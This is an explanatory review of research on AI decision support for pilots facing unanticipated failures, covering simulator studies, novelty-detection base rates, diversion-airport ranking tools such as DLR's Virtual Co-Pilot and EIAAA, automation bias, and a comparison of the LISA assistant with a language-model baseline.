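A NASA-funded simulator study, *Techniques For Improving Pilot Recovery From System Failures* (Pritchett, 2001), suggests that pilots need different help for failures they have trained for and failures they have not. In the study, 12 US Army pilots flew a Black Hawk helicopter simulator through 14 failures without knowing what would fail or when. An extra screen gave them one of six levels of information. The first was a general diagnosis, the third was a detailed diagnosis, and the sixth was an instruction on what to do.

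The pilots needed only to know which failure had occurred if they had trained for it, but they benefited from fuller information if they hadn't. Pritchett gives no figures for this contrast. The pilots responded correctly in 122 of 132 cases, which left too few errors to compare the six levels, so the findings about the levels rest on the pilots' own opinions. The share of pilots who found the screen helpful rose with more detail, but only up to the third level. Fewer said the screen had speeded up their decision when it gave an instruction than when it explained what the failure meant for the aircraft.

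In the last scenario, engine 1 was losing power, but the screen wrongly showed a failed drive shaft on engine 2, with an instruction to shut that engine down. Engine 1's low speed was consistent with both faults, but the torque gauges contradicted the screen. Five pilots ignored the screen and handled the real fault. Four shut down the good engine and crashed. Two began to follow the instruction by reducing the good engine's power, then noticed the mismatch and recovered. The last pilot also reduced power, then stopped and landed, saying that he "could not resolve the conflict".

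All 12 pilots had dealt correctly with a similar fault earlier in the session, so they knew enough to reject the advice. But in the scenario just before, the screen had correctly warned them of a danger that no other instrument showed, which gave them a reason to trust it. With so few pilots, the share who would crash in this way could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 65 percent, and even 10 percent would be alarming for a cockpit system.

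Training can also fail when a familiar emergency arrives in an unfamiliar way. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner and colleagues (2013) tested 18 airline pilots who flew the Boeing 747-400 on three events that airline pilots practise: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots responded appropriately and in much the same way when the events were presented as in training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the events came unexpectedly.

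Research on expert decisions may explain both results. Experienced people usually recognise a situation as a familiar type, start with a plan that suits that type, and adjust it, rather than comparing a list of options. Pritchett notes that this works only if they have met something similar before, can judge where the plan will lead, and discover a bad choice early enough to make another. US Airways pilots had practised losing both engines, but always at 25,000 feet, and one engine always restarted, so the session taught them to recognise a problem that a restart would solve.

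A copilot could therefore only name a familiar failure but explain an unfamiliar one. To do that, the software has to determine which kind has occurred.

### Four ways to handle an unfamiliar failure

The simplest method is the nearest-match search that LeRAAT uses. For US Airways 1549, it would very likely have returned the dual-engine-failure checklist, because the alerts and the checklist's title describe the same fault. The NTSB concluded that this was the most applicable checklist in the handbook. But the aircraft was too low for it, and a similarity score does not test such conditions. Developers can store conditions such as a minimum altitude with each procedure and compare them with the flight data. This catches only the conditions somebody thought to record, so a general check such as time to the ground is valuable.

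Software can also diagnose faults using a model of the aircraft's systems. The model shows which pumps, pipes, cables and computers depend on one another, and the software looks for the most probable set of faults that would produce the observed readings if everything else were working. This could explain a combination of alerts that no procedure covers. The result depends heavily on what the model includes. Suppose three hydraulic systems each fail independently on one flight in 1,000. All three would then fail together on one flight in a billion. But if a bursting engine cuts all three on one flight in 10 million, that single cause is 100 times as likely as three separate failures.

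A model that contained only the connections between systems would not account for the second figure, and it would make total hydraulic failure look as unlikely as the DC-10's manufacturer thought it was. The model also has to include where the pipes run and what could hit them. Engine debris was a known hazard. The NTSB cites about 200 cases between 1976 and 1983 in which parts escaped from an airliner's engine, and the aircraft was significantly or severely damaged in 12 percent of them. Even a good systems model would not have predicted how the damaged DC-10 would fly, because its constant pull to the right came from damage to the airframe.

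A language model can attempt similar reasoning from the manuals without a purpose-built model. It may reach a plausible but wrong conclusion, like the models that closed the Piper's cowl flap to starve a fire. That mistake could be identified by checking the handbook, but an unanticipated situation would have no handbook page to check against.

Past accidents are another source of ideas. *A Pilot Study* describes LISA, an assistant that Arnold, Robertson and colleagues built and tested with pilots. It compares the state of the aircraft with accident and near-accident reports, which can supply precedents that never became procedures. Four years before United 232, the crew of a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 lost all hydraulic control and steered with engine thrust for about half an hour before crashing. A search of accident reports in 1989 could have found that case even though the DC-10's manuals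 had nothing on this kind of failure. But an accident report records what one crew tried, and seldom what would have worked better. The record of US Airways 1549 supports ditching in a calm river in daylight, but offers little guidance for rough water at night.

Finally, software can try to detect that a situation is novel, meaning unlike anything in its training data or its documents. One common method measures how far the current readings are from normal ones, allowing for the way the readings usually move together. For readings *x*, with averages *μ* and a covariance matrix Σ that records how they vary together, the squared distance is

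*d*² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*).

For example, an engine's speed and fuel flow normally rise together, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above average, *d*² is about 4, which is unremarkable. If fuel flow is two standard deviations above average and speed is two below, *d*² is 80. Each reading is as far from its average as before, but the engine is turning too slowly for the fuel it is receiving.

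Unusual readings don't always mean that a suitable checklist is missing. A fire in a particular engine may be very rare in recorded flights and still have an excellent checklist. A checklist can also be unsuitable when every reading is familiar, for example because it takes longer than the crew has. A detector trained on flight data can find unusual readings, but to find an unsuitable checklist, the software has to check the procedure against the situation.

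### Why most novelty warnings would be false

Even an accurate detector would give mostly false warnings, because novel cases are rare. Suppose one abnormal event in 500 is truly novel. A detector catches 95 percent of the novel events and gives a false alarm on 1 percent of the others. Over 50,000 abnormal events, the results would be:

| | Warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 95 | 5 |
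| Covered by a procedure | 499 | 49,401 |

Of the 594 warnings, only 95 are right, or about 16 percent. In general, if *b* is the share of events that are novel, *t* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the probability that a warning is right is

*bt* / [ *bt* + (1 − *b*)*f* ].

Improving detection hardly helps, because even perfect detection would raise the share of correct warnings to only 17 percent. To make half of the warnings correct, the developer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1 percent to about 0.19 percent.

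The detector would help more if it ran only when there was already some reason for doubt, such as several simultaneous alerts or a completed procedure that has not worked. If one in 20 of those events is novel, the same detector is right 83 percent of the time. However, waiting for these signs delays its warning. The crew of United 232 could have waited for a second sign of trouble, but the crew of US Airways 1549 had no time to finish a procedure before doubting it.

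A warning that is usually wrong can still be worth giving if pilots can check it quickly. In the original example, there are about five false warnings for each correct one, so under the threshold rule for interruptions, a correct warning has to prevent more than about five times the harm that a false one causes. Whether a warning meets this threshold depends on its wording. A crew falsely told that "no procedure applies" may abandon a good checklist. If the message is "this checklist is for failures above 20,000 feet", the pilots can glance at the altimeter and carry on if the warning is wrong.

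The 95 percent is also the least certain number in the example. A developer can measure false alarms on thousands of ordinary events, but has to invent most of the novel events needed to measure detection.

### Five requirements that developers could test

These accidents and experiments suggest five things a crew should be able to expect from a copilot when no procedure applies. No regulator has issued the list in this form.

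A copilot should tell the crew when no procedure matches. On United 232, it would have been correct to say so immediately. Developers can test this with pairs of scenarios, such as a double engine failure at 25,000 feet and the same failure at 3,000 feet. The copilot should offer the checklist in the first case and reject it in the second. Developers can also delete a procedure from the document store and see whether the copilot reports that none matches or offers the closest remaining one. They also have to count how often it rejects a checklist that does apply, just as they count needless refusals to answer.

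An AI copilot should also keep quoted advice separate from inferred advice. For the flaps on US Airways 1549, a good message would have quoted the handbook's statement that only the slats would extend, given the actual pressure in all three hydraulic systems, and added, marked as an inference, that the flaps would probably work. Researchers can test the display by asking pilots after a scenario which steps came from the manual and which the software inferred, since even accurate labels fail if pilots can't tell the difference.

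When time allows, the first steps should be reversible. In the helicopter study, seven pilots at first followed the false display. The four who immediately shut down the good engine crashed, while the three who first reduced its power all landed or flew on. Those three had also misdiagnosed the problem, but reducing power left them time to discover the mistake. An examiner can classify each action by whether the crew can undo it and how long that would take, then count how often the copilot recommends a permanent step when a reversible one would have tested the diagnosis. Some emergencies will need an exception. A crew with a fire on board may have to discharge an extinguisher at once, and the captain of US Airways 1549 had to commit to the river within about two minutes.

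The copilot should show what evidence would change each diagnosis. In the helicopter study, one extra line saying that torque will be low if the shaft on engine 2 has failed would have been enough. The gauge showed high torque, so the pilot could have rejected the diagnosis at a glance. Without such a line, five of the 12 Army pilots rejected the false advice from the start. Researchers can test this by giving pilots a false diagnosis, including the extra line for half of them, and comparing how many in each group catch the error.

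The last requirement is that the AI copilot stay silent when the pilot needs to concentrate on flying. The dispatcher's question about Lincoln was reasonable, but it came when the crew of United 232 were struggling to line up with an airport. On US Airways 1549, however, the ground-proximity alerts suppressed a low-speed warning that the captain needed. Near the ground, an AI copilot should therefore hold back its diagnosis and suggestions but never delay a warning about speed or height. In a simulator, researchers can count the messages that arrive during critical moments and measure whether the pilot's control of speed gets worse after each one.

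These requirements can conflict. Labels, evidence and alternatives all take time to read, and the Army pilots saw no benefit in information beyond a detailed diagnosis. The crew of US Airways 1549 had three and a half minutes, with time for perhaps two short messages, while the Qantas crew spent 50 minutes on their alerts and would have had time to read all three.

### Whether anyone can specify competence in advance

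A regulator could object that approving a copilot for unforeseen situations is contradictory. Approval depends on testing against written requirements, and a situation is no longer unforeseen once somebody has written a test for it. A copilot could pass every invented scenario and still fail in the first real one, and its developers would have no grounds for claiming that it wouldn't.

The best reply is that the five requirements specify conduct, which an examiner can check even when nobody could have specified the right response to the emergency in advance. The examiner can establish whether the copilot reported that it had no procedure, labelled its inferences and avoided permanent steps. Investigators already judge pilots partly in this way. The NTSB called the United 232 crew's performance "highly commendable" although the landing failed. It credited their teamwork, which United had trained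 for a decade without this emergency in mind.

Tests can also resemble real unforeseen situations more closely than the objection implies. A scenario has to be new only to the copilot and its developers, so independent pilots and engineers could write scenarios and keep them secret until the test. How many scenarios they would need is a difficult statistical question.

This reply justifies only limited trust. The Boeing 747 pilots in the study by Casner and colleagues responded well to events presented as they had practised them, but unreliably when the same events surprised them. A copilot that behaves well in tests may also become unreliable when the readings are unlike any in those tests. Labelling an inference honestly also doesn't make it correct. A copilot that met all five requirements could still propose a bad plan, so the crew would have to judge the plan itself, and limits such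 as run-time assurance would have to restrict what the software could do without the crew.

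## Helping the crew choose where to land

A crew with a failure that no checklist covers still has to land somewhere. A diversion is a landing at an airport other than the planned one, and diversion advice is the most developed form of decision support for abnormal flights. Only a limited number of airports are within reach, and databases and weather services already hold most of the facts about them. Software can therefore compare these airports without a full diagnosis of the failure, as long as it has accurate figures for how far the damaged aircraft can fly and how much runway it needs.

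In *Development of the Explainable Intelligent Alternate Airport Assistant (EIAAA)*, Niermann, Küls and colleagues cite estimates that 0.2 to 0.3 percent of flights in American and European airspace divert. When a flight diverts, the crew collects the weather from controllers or the radar, the state of the aircraft from ECAM, and the airline's wishes by satellite phone. Many airlines teach the FOR-DEC sequence for making the decision: facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check. The whole process can take up to 20 minutes. At 450 knots the aircraft covers 150 nautical miles in that time, so an airport that was within reach at the start may no longer be.

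### From a list of airports to a ranking

The software starts with the airports in range and removes any that break a hard limit. The runway must be long enough, the weather good enough for the available approach, the crosswind within limits, and the fuel sufficient. A failure can change these limits. *Evaluation of an Alternate Airport Assistant Prototype*, by Paul, González Cabeza and Schmitz, gives the example of a jammed rudder, which lowers an A320's maximum crosswind for landing to 15 knots. The software would then remove an airport with a 20-knot crosswind.

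Next, the software scores the remaining airports on preferences. In a weighted sum, each airport gets a score *s* on each criterion, each criterion has a weight *w*, and the total is

*S* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ.

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) used this method in an experimental system described in *Beyond Recommendations*. The system penalises falling short of a criterion more than it rewards exceeding it. That suits runway length, because a second spare kilometre is worth much less than the first.

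DLR's Virtual Co-Pilot, a tablet app from its NICo project (Next Generation Intelligent Cockpit), uses four criteria for choosing where to land: distance, fuel on arrival, crosswind and stop margin (the runway left once the aircraft has stopped). *DLR project NICo* (Schmitz and Buch, 2026) describes the groundwork, in which eleven pilots worked through two failures without time pressure.

The app ranks airports with a method called TOPSIS, as González Cabeza, Petersen and colleagues explain in *DLR Project NICo*. The method constructs two imaginary airports, one with the best value on every criterion and one with the worst. After scaling and weighting the criteria, it calculates each real airport's distance from the best (*d*⁺) and from the worst (*d*⁻). The score is

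*c* = *d*⁻ / (*d*⁺ + *d*⁻).

An airport that lies 0.1 from the best and 0.3 from the worst scores 0.75. All four criteria have equal weight unless the pilot changes the weights.

Neither method uses machine learning. Guzman et al. applied machine learning to the same choice. Their neural network was 82.2 percent accurate, and a more transparent model did better. However, measuring accuracy requires an agreed right answer, and Zhang and colleagues point out that most diversion decisions don't have one.

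DLR's other airport assistant, EIAAA, uses 16 categories of information to recommend three airports. The crew selects a mode, which changes the weights. The weights in the medical mode account for the journey from the airport to the hospital, so a slightly more distant airport can rank higher if the patient would reach treatment sooner. If no airport meets every limit, EIAAA suggests the ones with the lowest risk, warns the crew, and lets them decide which limit to break. This is sensible in an unanticipated situation, where an empty list would be useless.

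EIAAA also favours airports ahead of the aircraft, because the aircraft keeps moving while the crew decides. Niermann and colleagues found that crews accept these airports more readily, although the best one may be behind the aircraft. An accurate flying time, including the turn and the delay while the crew decides, would already account for this movement, so any further preference for airports ahead would only reinforce the crew's bias. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations* reports that DLR is developing EIAAA in its Hawkeye project until 2027 and that another DLR system, IPAS, also suggests diversion airports.

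### How braking can reverse the order

Suppose an aircraft has stuck flaps and three airports in range. Airport A is 15 minutes away and has a 2,500-metre runway. B is 25 minutes away with 2,900 metres, and C is 40 minutes away with 3,600 metres. The software scores flight time from 1 at 10 minutes down to 0 at 60 minutes. It scores the stop margin from 0 if no runway is left to 1 if 1,000 metres or more are left. Both criteria have equal weight.

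On a dry runway the aircraft needs 1,500 metres to stop. If rain has made braking worse at all three airports, the aircraft needs 2,400 metres.

| Airport | Time score | Stop margin, dry | Total, dry | Stop margin, wet | Total, wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1,000 m | 0.95 | 100 m | 0.50 |
| B | 0.7 | 1,400 m | 0.85 | 500 m | 0.60 |
| C | 0.4 | 2,100 m | 0.70 | 1,200 m | 0.70 |

The order reverses, even though the weights and distances are the same. If the airline also requires a 15 percent buffer, the aircraft needs 2,760 metres on a wet runway, and A fails the hard limit.

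B overtakes A well before that, once the aircraft needs more than 1,700 metres, only 200 more than on a dry runway. A crew that sees only the ranking can't tell how little it would take to change it. The 1,700-metre figure would be more useful to them than the scores, because they could ask the controller how well the last aircraft had braked. Pilots can change the runway condition in the Virtual Co-Pilot's landing calculations, so they could look for such a threshold themselves if they had the time and thought to do it.

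### What DLR's pilots said

Seven crews of two pilots tried the Virtual Co-Pilot in a full-motion A320 simulator. Shortly after take-off, the flaps stuck between two positions, which increased fuel consumption and landing distance. Several airports also had bad weather. DLR (2025) reports that eleven of the fourteen pilots said the system helped them decide more quickly.

The pilots may well be right, since the app spares them a good deal of searching and arithmetic, but the trial didn't test their opinion. González Cabeza and colleagues give no decision times, and no crew flew the scenario without the app for comparison.

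Twelve pilots in the trial rated their workload on the NASA-TLX questionnaire, and their average score was 7.41 out of 100. González Cabeza and colleagues take this as a sign that the app lowers workload, but that claim also needs a comparison with pilots working without the app. A score that low suggests that the scenario was easy, with hardly any workload for an app to remove. They say the app could be most useful when workload is high, but the malfunction they chose was not time-critical.

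The two pilots' tablets were also not synchronised. If the captain gave more weight to fuel and the first officer did not, they could see different rankings of the same airports. The difference could start a useful discussion or waste several minutes, depending on whether they understood the cause.

Paul and colleagues showed an earlier prototype to 14 pilots by video conference. The pilots rated most features favourably. Their least favourite was a screen of bar charts comparing the airports. Each bar's height was relative to the largest value for that criterion, which some pilots found hard to interpret. Thirteen wanted the filters to cover more of an airline's practical needs, such as maintenance, medical care and a second independent runway. The pilots could not operate the prototype themselves, so their ratings of how easy it was to use are weak evidence.

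NICo also tried help from pilots on the ground, who acted as remote co-pilots for up to eight simulated aircraft at once. They too said they could support the pilot in the air quickly and safely.

### Telling the software what matters

Pilots using the Virtual Co-Pilot adjust the weights of individual criteria. Pilots in the Haiku research project instead told an assistant called COMBI what they wanted to achieve. *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation*, by Hentati, Letouze and colleagues, describes three goals: passenger comfort, airline profitability and "pilot cognitive comfort", meaning a route that is less mentally demanding to fly. The pilot ranks the goals on a triangular control, and the assistant proposes routes with a score for each goal.

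Six airline pilots talked through a mock-up of a flight from Marseille to Munich in bad weather. They compared three versions of the AI assistant, based on EASA's categories of AI assistance. The decision-support version offered three routes that all prioritized the pilot's top goal. The cooperative version offered a single route when the threat was minor. The collaborative version offered two routes, one that spread the sacrifice evenly over the other two goals and one chosen by weighing the sacrifice against the gain.

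In Hentati and colleagues' study, pilots rated plain decision support the most useful and the cooperative version the least. The researchers had expected decisions to improve with each step from support to collaboration. The pilots decided fastest with the cooperative version, though the paper gives no decision times. The researchers suspected that some pilots accepted the cooperative version's single route simply because it was there. The study tested only six pilots with a mock-up, so its results can only suggest a pattern. Average trust was 2.75 out of 5 and did not noticeably change after the pilots had used the assistant.

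The pilots understood comfort and profit but had trouble with the goal about their own mental effort. A bigger problem for damaged aircraft is that COMBI shows safety as a fixed 100 percent and lets the pilot trade off only these three goals. After a serious failure, the crew often has to weigh one danger against another, such as a short runway nearby against another half-hour in the air, and none of the three goals covers that choice.

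### Recommendations against continuous support

Zhang and colleagues object that a ranked list gives pilots an answer before they have worked through the early steps of FOR-DEC, so they reason backwards from it. Pilots can then either accept the answer and miss whatever the software left out, or check it by redoing much of the analysis and lose the time the software was supposed to save.

Their alternative is to support pilots continuously. A table of nearby airports stays on the tablet throughout the flight, with possible problems highlighted in yellow or red. In an emergency the highlights change to suit the type of emergency, but the system never recommends an airport. The table is meant to help pilots maintain the backup plan they already keep in mind during cruise. Paul and colleagues summarise an earlier study by Zhang, Storath and others, which found that pilots do not trust such tools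 easily and resist attempts to adjust their trust while they are deciding.

For the comparison, 32 professional pilots each flew a desktop A320 simulator alone. Eight had a plain table of facts, eight had recommendations, eight had continuous support, and eight had continuous support in cruise followed by recommendations in the emergency. All faced the same three emergencies in the same order.

In the third and most revealing scenario, Hamburg airport had closed after a power cut, and the system first recommended nearby Hanover. Other aircraft bound for Hamburg would also go there, but the software had no information about traffic. If a pilot brought up traffic, the researchers said that Hanover was running out of room.

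| Version | Chose Hanover | Avoided Hanover because of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Plain table | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

Recommendations clearly did harm here, even though the researchers had told every pilot that the AI ignored anything not shown in the table. The difference from the plain table is statistically significant (*p* = 0.02, one-sided test). One pilot described the reflex to follow the AI as "if it says so, then we'll take Hanover".

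The evidence that continuous support is better than recommendations is much weaker. Zhang and colleagues compared each version only with the plain table. Comparing the two directly with the same test gives a *p* of about 0.30, so the difference between six and four could easily be chance. With continuous support, only one more pilot avoided Hanover because of traffic than with recommendations, and both groups did worse than the pilots with no AI.

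The highlights may be partly to blame. Seven of the eight pilots with the plain table chose Berlin, where the runways were slightly wet. The system marked Berlin's "medium to good" braking in red. Pilots with the plain table dismissed the wet runways in a few words or didn't mention them, but many of the others found the red hard to ignore, even though they knew the braking was adequate. A badly chosen highlight threshold can therefore steer a crew almost like a recommendation.

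### Did checking the answer take longer?

Zhang and colleagues timed each decision from when the pilot opened the system, or switched it to emergency mode, until the pilot named an airport. In the first emergency, an engine failure after departure from Geneva, pilots with recommendations decided about 85 seconds sooner than those with the plain table. The gain was 99 seconds with continuous support and 119 with both. The 85-second gain was just short of statistical significance at the usual 5 percent level. Still, there is no sign that checking a recommendation took longer than working without one.

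The second emergency fits their argument better. A passenger had a heart attack over the Atlantic, and all but one of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca, the nearest airport. Pilots with recommendations were about as slow as those with the plain table, because they still had to check Casablanca for problems. Pilots with both forms of support were 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, a difference Zhang and colleagues call significant, but only at a 10 percent threshold (*p* = 0.073). Many of the pilots with both had already picked Casablanca during cruise, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan. The measured times exclude the time they spent with the table during cruise, though crews have time to spare then.

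In the Hamburg scenario, with no time pressure, the four groups took about the same time. So recommendations seem to save time when pilots need to compare several airports, but little when one is obvious. Pilots also had options between accepting a recommendation and repeating the analysis. Some edited the criteria to find out why their favourite airport had not come first, and one reconsidered his choice when he could not get the system to recommend it.

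In interviews, 30 of the 32 pilots said the main benefit was having the information in one place, which even the plain table provided. Seventeen found recommendations helpful or wanted them, and eleven rejected them or found them unhelpful. Seventeen also asked exactly what the figures included, such as whether the flight time covered the approach. They were less curious about how the AI worked.

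### Planning the path to the runway

After choosing an airport, the crew still has to descend and land there. Pritchett's report on failures in helicopters includes a second study, in which 12 airline pilots planned and flew emergency arrivals in a desktop simulator of a Boeing 747-400. They had 15 minutes to plan, with paper charts alone or with one of two versions of a computer planner. One version started empty and predicted the path the pilot's own plan would produce. The other started with a complete plan that the pilot could accept or change.

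In 6 of 72 runs, the pilot had not established a stable approach by 500 feet above the ground. Four of these were rushed descents in emergencies such as a fire. In five of the six, the pilot did not use the planner as the main reference, but pilots also flew many successful runs without relying on it, so this is weak evidence about whether the planner prevents such errors.

With the empty planner, pilots reported a higher workload while planning and took longer to land, partly because the plans they built were on average a minute and a half longer than the ready-made ones. Pilots strongly preferred the ready-made plan, but it did not significantly reduce landing time compared with paper charts.

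This result weighs against concluding from the Hanover scenario that software should leave all the reasoning to the pilot. The empty planner did that, but its pilots also had to enter a long series of turns, descents and speed changes on a clumsy keyboard. Continuous support requires almost no input and does its work before the emergency. How much work an aid gives the pilot may matter as much as whether it recommends anything.

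Pritchett also tested a planner with a wrong model of the aircraft. A failed aileron made the aircraft turn poorly to the left, but the planner's model had it turning poorly to the right. Of the four pilots who followed the planned path, three overshot the line to the runway, compared with two of the eight who did not. With so few pilots, the comparison is only suggestive, but a crew with unfamiliar damage would face the same risk of relying on a planner with a wrong model.

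## When pilots follow the advice and when they reject it

In Zhang and colleagues' Hamburg scenario, six of the eight pilots who received recommendations accepted bad advice and chose the airport that was running out of room. Pilots can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice, and a change that makes one mistake less common can make the other more common. Appropriate reliance means accepting the system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so measuring it requires both the share of wrong advice that pilots accept and the share of right advice that they reject.

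### Why one trust score is not enough

Suppose two groups of pilots each receive 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected | 8 of 80 (10%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Wrong advice accepted | 8 of 20 (40%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| All advice accepted | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Right advice accepted or wrong advice rejected | 84 of 100 | 68 of 100 |

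Both groups accept 80 recommendations and might well report the same trust on a questionnaire. But Group B's pilots can't tell right advice from wrong, since they accept 80 percent of each. If they had accepted everything, they would have made 80 good decisions instead of 68.

If *q* is the share of advice that is right, *r* the rate at which pilots reject right advice and *a* the rate at which they accept wrong advice, the overall acceptance rate is

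*q*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *q*)*a*.

Many combinations of *r* and *a* give the same total, and the harm from each mistake differs from case to case. A pilot who rejects a correct page reference loses a minute, while one who accepts a wrong instruction to shut down an engine may lose the aircraft. For warnings to go around, rejecting a correct one is more dangerous than accepting a wrong one.

### Two take-offs from Telluride

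In a 2025 simulator study led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Arnold and colleagues tested LISA, an AI assistant that uses a language model to advise pilots. They randomly assigned 23 pilots to either LISA or a baseline system. The pilots knew they would test one of two AI assistants, but not which one.

LISA read the aircraft's position, speed, attitude, fuel and engine instruments. It compared these readings with its accident reports, using a mix of rules and machine learning, and gave short warnings unprompted. The baseline was Claude 3 Opus, a language model from 2024, which could retrieve information from the aircraft's manuals, runway and airspace documents, and flying videos from YouTube. Pilots had to ask it questions by voice or keyboard.

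The pilots had to fly a fully loaded Beech G36, a single-engine light aircraft, out of the mountain airport at Telluride, Colorado. The researchers set the temperature to 39°C. Heat and altitude thin the air, so the aircraft performed as if it were at 14,065 feet. A 10-knot wind from the east favoured Runway 09, which slopes uphill towards a box canyon. Runway 27, in the opposite direction, was safer despite the tailwind.

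In the first scenario, the engine had already lost some of its power. The only sign was an engine speed of 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of at least 2,650, and pilots could pass only by rejecting the take-off. All of the baseline pilots took off, lost control and crashed, while 80 percent of the pilots with LISA passed.

The researchers then told the pilots the right answer and reset the simulator with a healthy engine. The pilots now had two attempts to climb to 14,500 feet. They needed the flaps up for take-off, which goes against habits from common training aircraft. They could find this setting in the 419-page handbook. All the LISA pilots succeeded, compared with 36 percent of the baseline pilots.

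Nine of the eleven baseline pilots did not consult the language model in the second scenario. The other two received false advice about the flaps and crashed. The model had applied the rule that a little flap helps on take-off, which holds for most training aircraft, even though its document store contained the correct handbook. Arnold and colleagues stress that the advice confirmed an assumption the pilots already held. It removed the doubt that had led them to ask the right question.

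### What the comparison can and cannot separate

The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Arnold and colleagues don't state how many pilots flew with LISA, and they report only pilots who chose to fly, but the percentages fit a group of ten. If the assistants made no difference, a gap this large in LISA's favour would occur about once in 4,500 trials for the first scenario and once in 350 for the second.

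The cause of the gap is much harder to identify. LISA gave its warnings unprompted, kept them short and drew on accident reports. It also had live engine data, while Arnold and colleagues describe no such connection for the baseline. The baseline language model therefore could not detect the weak engine unless a pilot noticed the low reading and asked about it, and by then the pilot would have had little need to ask. A fairer test would give both systems the same flight data and vary one thing at a time, such as whether the assistant speaks first.

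The scenarios also suited LISA because they copied two real accidents from NTSB reports, the same source LISA draws on. Arnold and colleagues do not mention removing those two reports from its collection. In the second scenario, LISA warned against Runway 09, reminded the pilot to set the flaps, and gave a climb speed. The researchers call the solution trivial for a pilot who has the right information. This is good evidence that pilots benefit from a timely reminder of a known hazard, but it does not show whether LISA helps with a hazard missing from the reports.

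The false flap advice strongly suggests that such an error can reach a pilot, but we can learn little from it about how often such errors cause crashes. Seven of the eleven baseline pilots crashed in the second scenario, and five of those seven had not consulted the model. If consulting it made no difference, there would still be about a 38 percent chance that both pilots who did consult it would be among the seven.

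A current language model might well answer the flap question correctly. But in Yuan and colleagues' tests, stronger models still made the same kind of mistake. They applied a sensible general rule instead of the aircraft's handbook, although they did not have the handbook's text.

A crew would need to know how often pilots accept wrong advice, and the study doesn't establish this. Both pilots who received wrong advice from the baseline accepted it, but two pilots are too few to estimate a rate. Arnold and colleagues report no wrong advice from LISA, so there is no rate for it either, and pilots using it might have followed a false warning as readily as a true one. One new pilot deliberately ignored LISA's correct advice, then blamed it for not preventing the accidents.

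The pilots' ratings can't supply the missing information either. Pilots tended to rate a system higher when they had flown better, and some who gave the baseline a middling score had hardly used it or did not want to offend the researchers.

### Automation bias in older experiments

Psychologists studied pilots' reliance on computers long before language models. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) describes the bias as using automated cues in place of careful searching and thinking. It leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, the pilot follows wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it. In an omission error, the pilot misses a problem because the automation did not report it.

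In the best-known case, researchers programmed the alert display to show a false engine fire message during simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that they had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down anyway. Afterwards, they wrote on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

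So the pilots knew the right rule but did not follow it. Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had never been there. This is a serious problem for studies that rely on interviews, because a pilot may sincerely report checking evidence that did not exist. Eye tracking or a log of the pages a pilot opened would be a better record.

Larger experiments with students allow researchers to count the errors. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes a test in which 80 students did a simplified flying task with or without a computer that told them when to respond. The students knew that their gauges were always right and that the computer could be wrong. Out of 100 events, the computer missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

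Students without the computer missed 3 percent of the six unreported events, and students with it missed 41 percent. Those with the computer also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65 percent. Yet they guessed that its instructions were right only 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent. They would therefore have appeared too sceptical on a trust questionnaire.

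The computer still helped overall. On the 88 events it handled correctly, students with it made about 83 correct responses, compared with 72 for those without it. On the 12 it handled badly, they made about six, compared with 12. The net gain was about five correct responses per 100 events. If people kept behaving this way and all errors did equal harm, the computer would stop being useful once it was wrong on about one event in five. But if an error on a badly handled event did five times as much harm as any other, the limit would be about one in 21. This computer was wrong on 12 in 100, so it would do more harm than good. Better average performance is therefore not enough to justify an aid whose rare mistakes are dangerous.

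In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka added the word "Verify" to each instruction, told some students that they must verify, and had some work in pairs. None of these measures significantly reduced either kind of error. The result for pairs is evidence against the assumption that a second pilot will catch an AI copilot's mistakes. However, the students acting as copilots were also doing multiplication problems and had none of the training that airline pilots get in challenging a colleague.

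Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but perhaps careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

### DLR's advisory system and the case for everyday use

DLR has been using its Intelligent Pilot Advisory System (IPAS), a research system for airliners, to study how pilots judge advice. Djartov and Würfel (2025) write in *Navigating Decisions in the Cockpit* that the system currently focuses on choosing an airport in an emergency. When IPAS recognises a malfunction, it shows what the fault means for the flight and what the crew now needs from an airport. It then rates the airports and marks each with coloured symbols for distance, runway, wind, weather, visibility and airport operations. A pilot who doubts a rating can open a page with the values behind it.

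*User-Centered Design of an Intelligent Pilot Advisory System for Non-Emergency Scenarios* (Ternus, 2024) extends IPAS to ordinary flights, where it monitors the route and destination and reports problems. One reason is that emergencies are so rare that pilots who used IPAS only in emergencies would have no experience to help them decide whether to trust it.

Her argument draws on Lee and See's 2004 account of trust in automation. They hold that people rely on trust when a system is too complex to understand fully, and that trust should be calibrated, meaning that it matches what the system can do. Trust should also have resolution, rising and falling with the system's ability. Group B in the earlier example has no resolution because its pilots accept good and bad advice equally often. Trust should also have specificity, because a pilot may have good reason to trust a copilot's search for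 a manual page and little reason to trust its diagnosis of an unfamiliar fault.

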